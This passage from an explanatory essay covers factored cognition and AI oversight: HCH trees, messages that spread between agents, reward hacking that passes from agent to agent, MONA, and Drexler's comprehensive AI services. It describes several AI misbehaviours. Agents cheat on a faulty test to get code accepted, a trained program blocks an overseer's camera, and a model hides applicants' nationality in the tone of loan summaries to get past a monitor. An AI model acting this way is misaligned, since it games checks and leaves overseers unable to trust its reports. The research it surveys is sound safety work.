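For example, a charity might ask its workers for 10,000 fundraising letters and keep the one that raises the most money in a trial. If one letter in a thousand is misleading, and misleading letters raise more, the winner will probably be one of the ten misleading letters, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. The rule for choosing the winner causes this problem, and the charity can fix it by having someone reject misleading letters before the trial. A tree that only adds up columns of numbers doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't choose anything.

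This is a better position than the one Yudkowsky attacked, because it gives the designers something specific to look for. But they have to find every such rule, and they can't avoid selection altogether, because Christiano's substitute for insight was a large search. Harder problems require the tree to evaluate more candidates, which increases the chance of selecting a bad one.

### X and only X

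Checking the winning candidate helps only if the check covers everything that matters. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. You can confirm that it solves a thousand scrambled cubes, but the same program might also send mobile phone signals by varying the activity of the computer's memory, and your test would never show it. It is easy to train a program to solve cubes and to test whether it does, but you want a program that does only that, and nobody can list all the hidden extras to test for.

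This is one reason why the success of proof assistants is only partly reassuring. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a mathematician who trusts the statement can use the theorem without running anything. But a program, a drug or an economic policy has effects in the world after it has been checked, including some that nobody tested for.

Yudkowsky was interested in Christiano's approach because it suggested a way around the problem. If an AI imitated a trustworthy person exactly, its work would contain nothing that the person's own work lacked. An imitation that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise the same would probably be fine too. But an imitation that only fooled a human judge could contain anything the judge couldn't notice. Exact imitation may also take more ability than the task itself. For example, a Go program that plays just like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku would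 be harder to build than one that beats him.

Even testing the imitations could take a lot of human work. Yudkowsky imagined a tree that sends a quadrillion messages, of which an untrustworthy AI could usefully corrupt a billion, or one in a million. He therefore thought that exposing the AI would take millions of comparisons with real people who had each thought for a day. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a few comparisons for each untrustworthy AI.

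Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't realistic and said he didn't rely on it. He wanted a smarter overseer to examine the weaker agent's internal reasoning as well as its output, so that it could tell when an action had a hidden purpose. Developers would also search for situations in which the agent would behave badly, or try to prove that there were none. He considered both problems hard, and wrote that if either proved impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed". So the safety of his plan depends on being able to inspect the workers' internal reasoning, as well as on the small pieces.

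### Messages that people pass on

Selection can happen in a tree even if nobody designs it. One critic of HCH imagined a worker far down the tree who ignores his question and instead writes, "The person at the top urgently needs to know this!", followed by an argument. If the worker above finds the argument convincing, she passes it on.

In a tree of a billion people with ten branches at each level, a message from the bottom has to convince about nine readers in turn. A message that convinces one reader in ten will reach the top about once in a billion attempts, while one that convinces nine in ten will get there 39 per cent of the time. If even one answer in a million contains an urgent message, there will be about a thousand such messages, and those that reach the top will be the most persuasive.

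Workers could learn to distrust such messages, and experiments would help expose false ones. The critic thought that people who watched for this failure might avoid it, and was much more optimistic about trees that could test their claims in a laboratory. A defender of factored cognition granted that the problem could be major, but saw little evidence from real organisations that it would make teams worthless.

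Language models provide some evidence. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote variations on a message, a program kept those that spread best from one AI agent to another, and the process repeated. The researchers then gave one message to an agent in a team of six that was supposed to be writing software. In one run, the message was about a love of whales, and the other agents took up a project to translate whale calls.

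They also tested longer chains, in which each agent met the next one briefly and then forgot the conversation, keeping only the files it had written. If each agent passes a message on to a quarter of those it meets, the message will tend to reach a growing number of agents once each meets more than four others. Many messages changed as they spread. One began as praise for America's technology and ended as a note about the type of processor and operating system the agents were using. Some spread just as well after losing their original point, as the critic of HCH would expect, since a message needs only to be repeated to spread.

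Other results were more reassuring. Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted a message calling for AI to dominate people. A brief warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. Messages also spread poorly when they had to pass through a single agent to reach the rest of the team, as they would at every level of a tree. Papadopoulos and colleagues called the risk "real but currently limited". They had bred the messages on purpose, so their results don't show how often a tree would produce such a message by accident.

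### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn bad habits from ordinary work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. If a test expected 2 + 3 to equal 6, for instance, a correct program would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write special code to pass particular tests, and to report a problem if they couldn't complete the task. A cheating agent would write a program that returned 6 for 2 + 3 and added correctly otherwise.

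Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted and see whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The model and its instructions against cheating were the same in both cases. A developer who tested this model only on its own would therefore have learned little about how it behaves in a team.

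A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

Checking every submission didn't solve the problem. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Correct programs always failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed the next agent a way to pass it. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent if it was marked as accepted.

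Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, no agent cheated except the planted one.

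This is strong evidence that a worker's good behaviour can depend on what the other workers do. It is weaker evidence of how often real teams go wrong, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, although other researchers had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

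The results partly favour small, separate tasks. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 per cent of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. So a worker who sees little of what others have done has fewer chances to pick up their habits. But Hugh's tree needed a shared store of answers to avoid doing the same work millions of times, and one accepted cheat in a shared store can reach every worker.

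### Judging the steps instead of the result

Vaid's agents cheated because the system judged them by a result, the number of tests they passed. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained why Ought wanted to supervise how an AI works instead of the outcome. Suppose a company trains an AI adviser by rewarding it for profits. The adviser will learn whatever raises the recorded profits, which could include deceiving the accountants. If the company instead rewards advice that looks sensible to a careful manager before anyone acts on it, the adviser gains nothing from tampering with the accounts.

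People already trust many things because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, although they had no record of similar telescopes to go by. Process supervision could also help with questions whose outcomes nobody can wait for, such as the effects of a policy in thirty years. But it works only when people can split a long task into short steps that they can judge.

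Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that developers would end up optimizing for outcomes anyway. A developer can usually improve a system's score by adjusting all its parts together, but after enough of this, the parts no longer have a meaning that anyone can inspect. Image recognition and language processing both went this way. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a system built from understandable steps might avoid this by rejecting changes that made any part's role less clear. One reader of Ought's argument asked why a company under pressure to get better results would build in such a rule. Another thought that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent describing the desired outcome more accurately. The software projects of 2026 mostly support the worry, because their developers relied heavily on tests of what the finished code did.

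A more precise version of the idea is MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to stop AI systems from learning harmful plans that take several steps, even if the overseer can't recognise those plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose each action for the sake of all the rewards that follow:

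*r*<sub>1</sub> + *γr*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the reward for the current step, *r*<sub>2</sub> is the reward for the next one, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With MONA, the agent learns only from *r*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>, where *a*<sub>1</sub> is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

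One of the three experiments used a simple game with two boxes and a hole. The program is supposed to push one box into the hole, after which a camera ends the game. The program gets one point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. If the honest solution takes ten moves, it earns 0.90. A program that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in, which earns 1.75 if it takes 25 moves. With ordinary training, the program learned this trick. MONA did not reward the program for blocking the camera, because doing so brought no immediate points and no approval.

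In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked only that the tests were correct. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. If the task is to recognise prime numbers and every test uses a number that isn't prime, a program that always answers "not prime" will pass. The model's score went up while its code got worse on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to a lower score but better code.

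The third experiment is the clearest example of acceptable pieces with an unacceptable whole. A model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any summary that referred to nationality. Under ordinary training, the summaries passed the monitor, but the model learned to hide the nationality in their tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Someone who read either summary alone would have seen nothing wrong. With MONA, changing the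 nationality did not affect the decisions.

The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals came back. The same could happen if an overseer consulted a prediction market. Traders might notice the signal, correctly predict a good score and lead the overseer to reward a trick she didn't understand.

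MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that simply listed the expected answers. So each step has to be too small to do serious damage, and for a very capable AI that might be very small. MONA removes only the incentive that training would have created, so a model that already had a harmful aim could still act on it.

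The loss of performance matters most for hard problems. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, experts at first took its move 37 for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and they didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes were still easy enough to catch. An agent could explain its idea before the overseer judges it, but that would give it an incentive to be persuasive. The discoveries that would justify building a powerful AI may look wrong to experts at first, and MONA gives up some of them for safety.

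### Services instead of agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applied the idea of limited pieces to all of advanced AI. Drexler expected developers to build many services, each doing a definite task with limited resources. A translation service might become better than any human translator without planning a journey or running a company. Together, such services could do everything people hope to get from a single superintelligent agent, including developing new services.

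Drexler argued that optimising a system strongly for one narrow task can make it safer, because it becomes less suited to other tasks, as a racing car is useless for carrying a busload of passengers. He also denied that a collection of services would naturally act like a single agent with one goal. One service can propose a plan while a competitor criticises it. A fixed function "cannot negotiate", so it can't secretly agree to help another system.

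Critics of advanced AI sometimes imagine telling a superintelligent agent to cure cancer and finding that it has kidnapped people for experiments. Drexler instead divides the work among different systems that model cells, design experiments, compare proposals and predict which plans people would object to, while scientists, doctors and regulators approve the steps that need approval. He accepted that people could combine these services into a dangerous agent, and that one might emerge by accident.

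Richard Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. He doubted that many complex tasks split cleanly. To write his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it, and he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He also argued that services that need the same abilities would be cheaper to build as one system. He still thought a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent, but his main doubt was whether people would stop at services and not go on to build a unified agent.

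The services may end up combined without anyone deciding to combine them. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. For example, a team of specialised agents might produce a financial report that none of them could have written alone. If agents can find one another and buy one another's help, the patchwork might not need a coordinator. It might also use people for physical work or specialist advice while setting its own objectives.

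This would be awkward for regulators, who would have no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggested looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. They proposed running large groups inside controlled markets, cut off from the open internet, with people approving outputs before they affect anything outside. They tested neither the hypothesis nor the safeguards. Their picture fits 2025 better than 2026, because most of OpenAI's mathematical results in October 2026 came from single agents. This suggests that a patchwork is no longer the only likely route to very general ability. But if limited systems can be combined into something powerful, as supporters of factored cognition hope, the limits on each system are a poor guide to the danger of the combination.

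### Who holds the plan

If choosing the split is the hard part, as critics of factored cognition believe, then much of the danger moves to the coordinator. Ngo expected that a system able to combine many services for new tasks would need broad knowledge of the world, superhuman planning and long periods to carry out its plans. Developers hoped to avoid these by using limited systems. A coordinator with bad aims could also get its workers to cooperate, because they can't object to a plan they never see and it can word every subtask so that even a careful worker would accept it.

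Only some of the danger moves to the coordinator, because it has to put its requests into words, whereas a single agent can keep its whole plan inside a neural network, where people have trouble reading it. Overseers can keep the coordinator's requests, compare them and stop the work between rounds. They can also prevent it from acting in any way except by sending requests. This is an advantage if they can read what it writes. But the loan summaries show that ordinary sentences can carry hidden signals, and there may be too much to read. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent more than eight messages every second. Anyone following that would have to rely on summaries, and therefore trust whatever wrote them.

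The simplest remedy is to have a person coordinate, which has worked on projects of moderate size, such as Sumner's translation of Bun. Drexler thought people could keep this role even with much stronger AI, because the biggest decisions are rarely urgent and "if AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." A president or a chief executive could take a week to choose among them.

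Ngo answered that a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice adds only delay, so companies would be under pressure to do without one. Even before that happens, someone choosing from a list can pick only what is on it, and if every option leads to the same hidden result, the choice makes no difference. Human coordinators are therefore a strong safeguard only if they understand the work well enough to add an option of their own, and they often won't when the problem is one that no person has been able to solve.

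A fixed program, like the one that ran the Towers of Hanoi experiment, is safer in one respect, because it has no aims and can't be persuaded to do anything. But someone has to know how to split the problem before writing such a program, so it can't be used for most of the problems for which people want a coordinator.

Even a fixed program can do harm if it selects for the wrong thing. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred messages with a program that kept only the ones that spread best. This produced messages that turned a team of software agents towards AI supremacy, even though the program did not select for that subject.

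The remaining option is to split the coordinator's job too, so that no single system holds the whole plan. Ngo guessed that Drexler would give this answer, and Christiano's trees work this way, with each worker coordinating only the few below it. Splitting the job would remove the one system that everybody has to trust. But nobody could then notice what the whole tree is doing unless another system read the complete record, and that system would have to be both capable and trustworthy.
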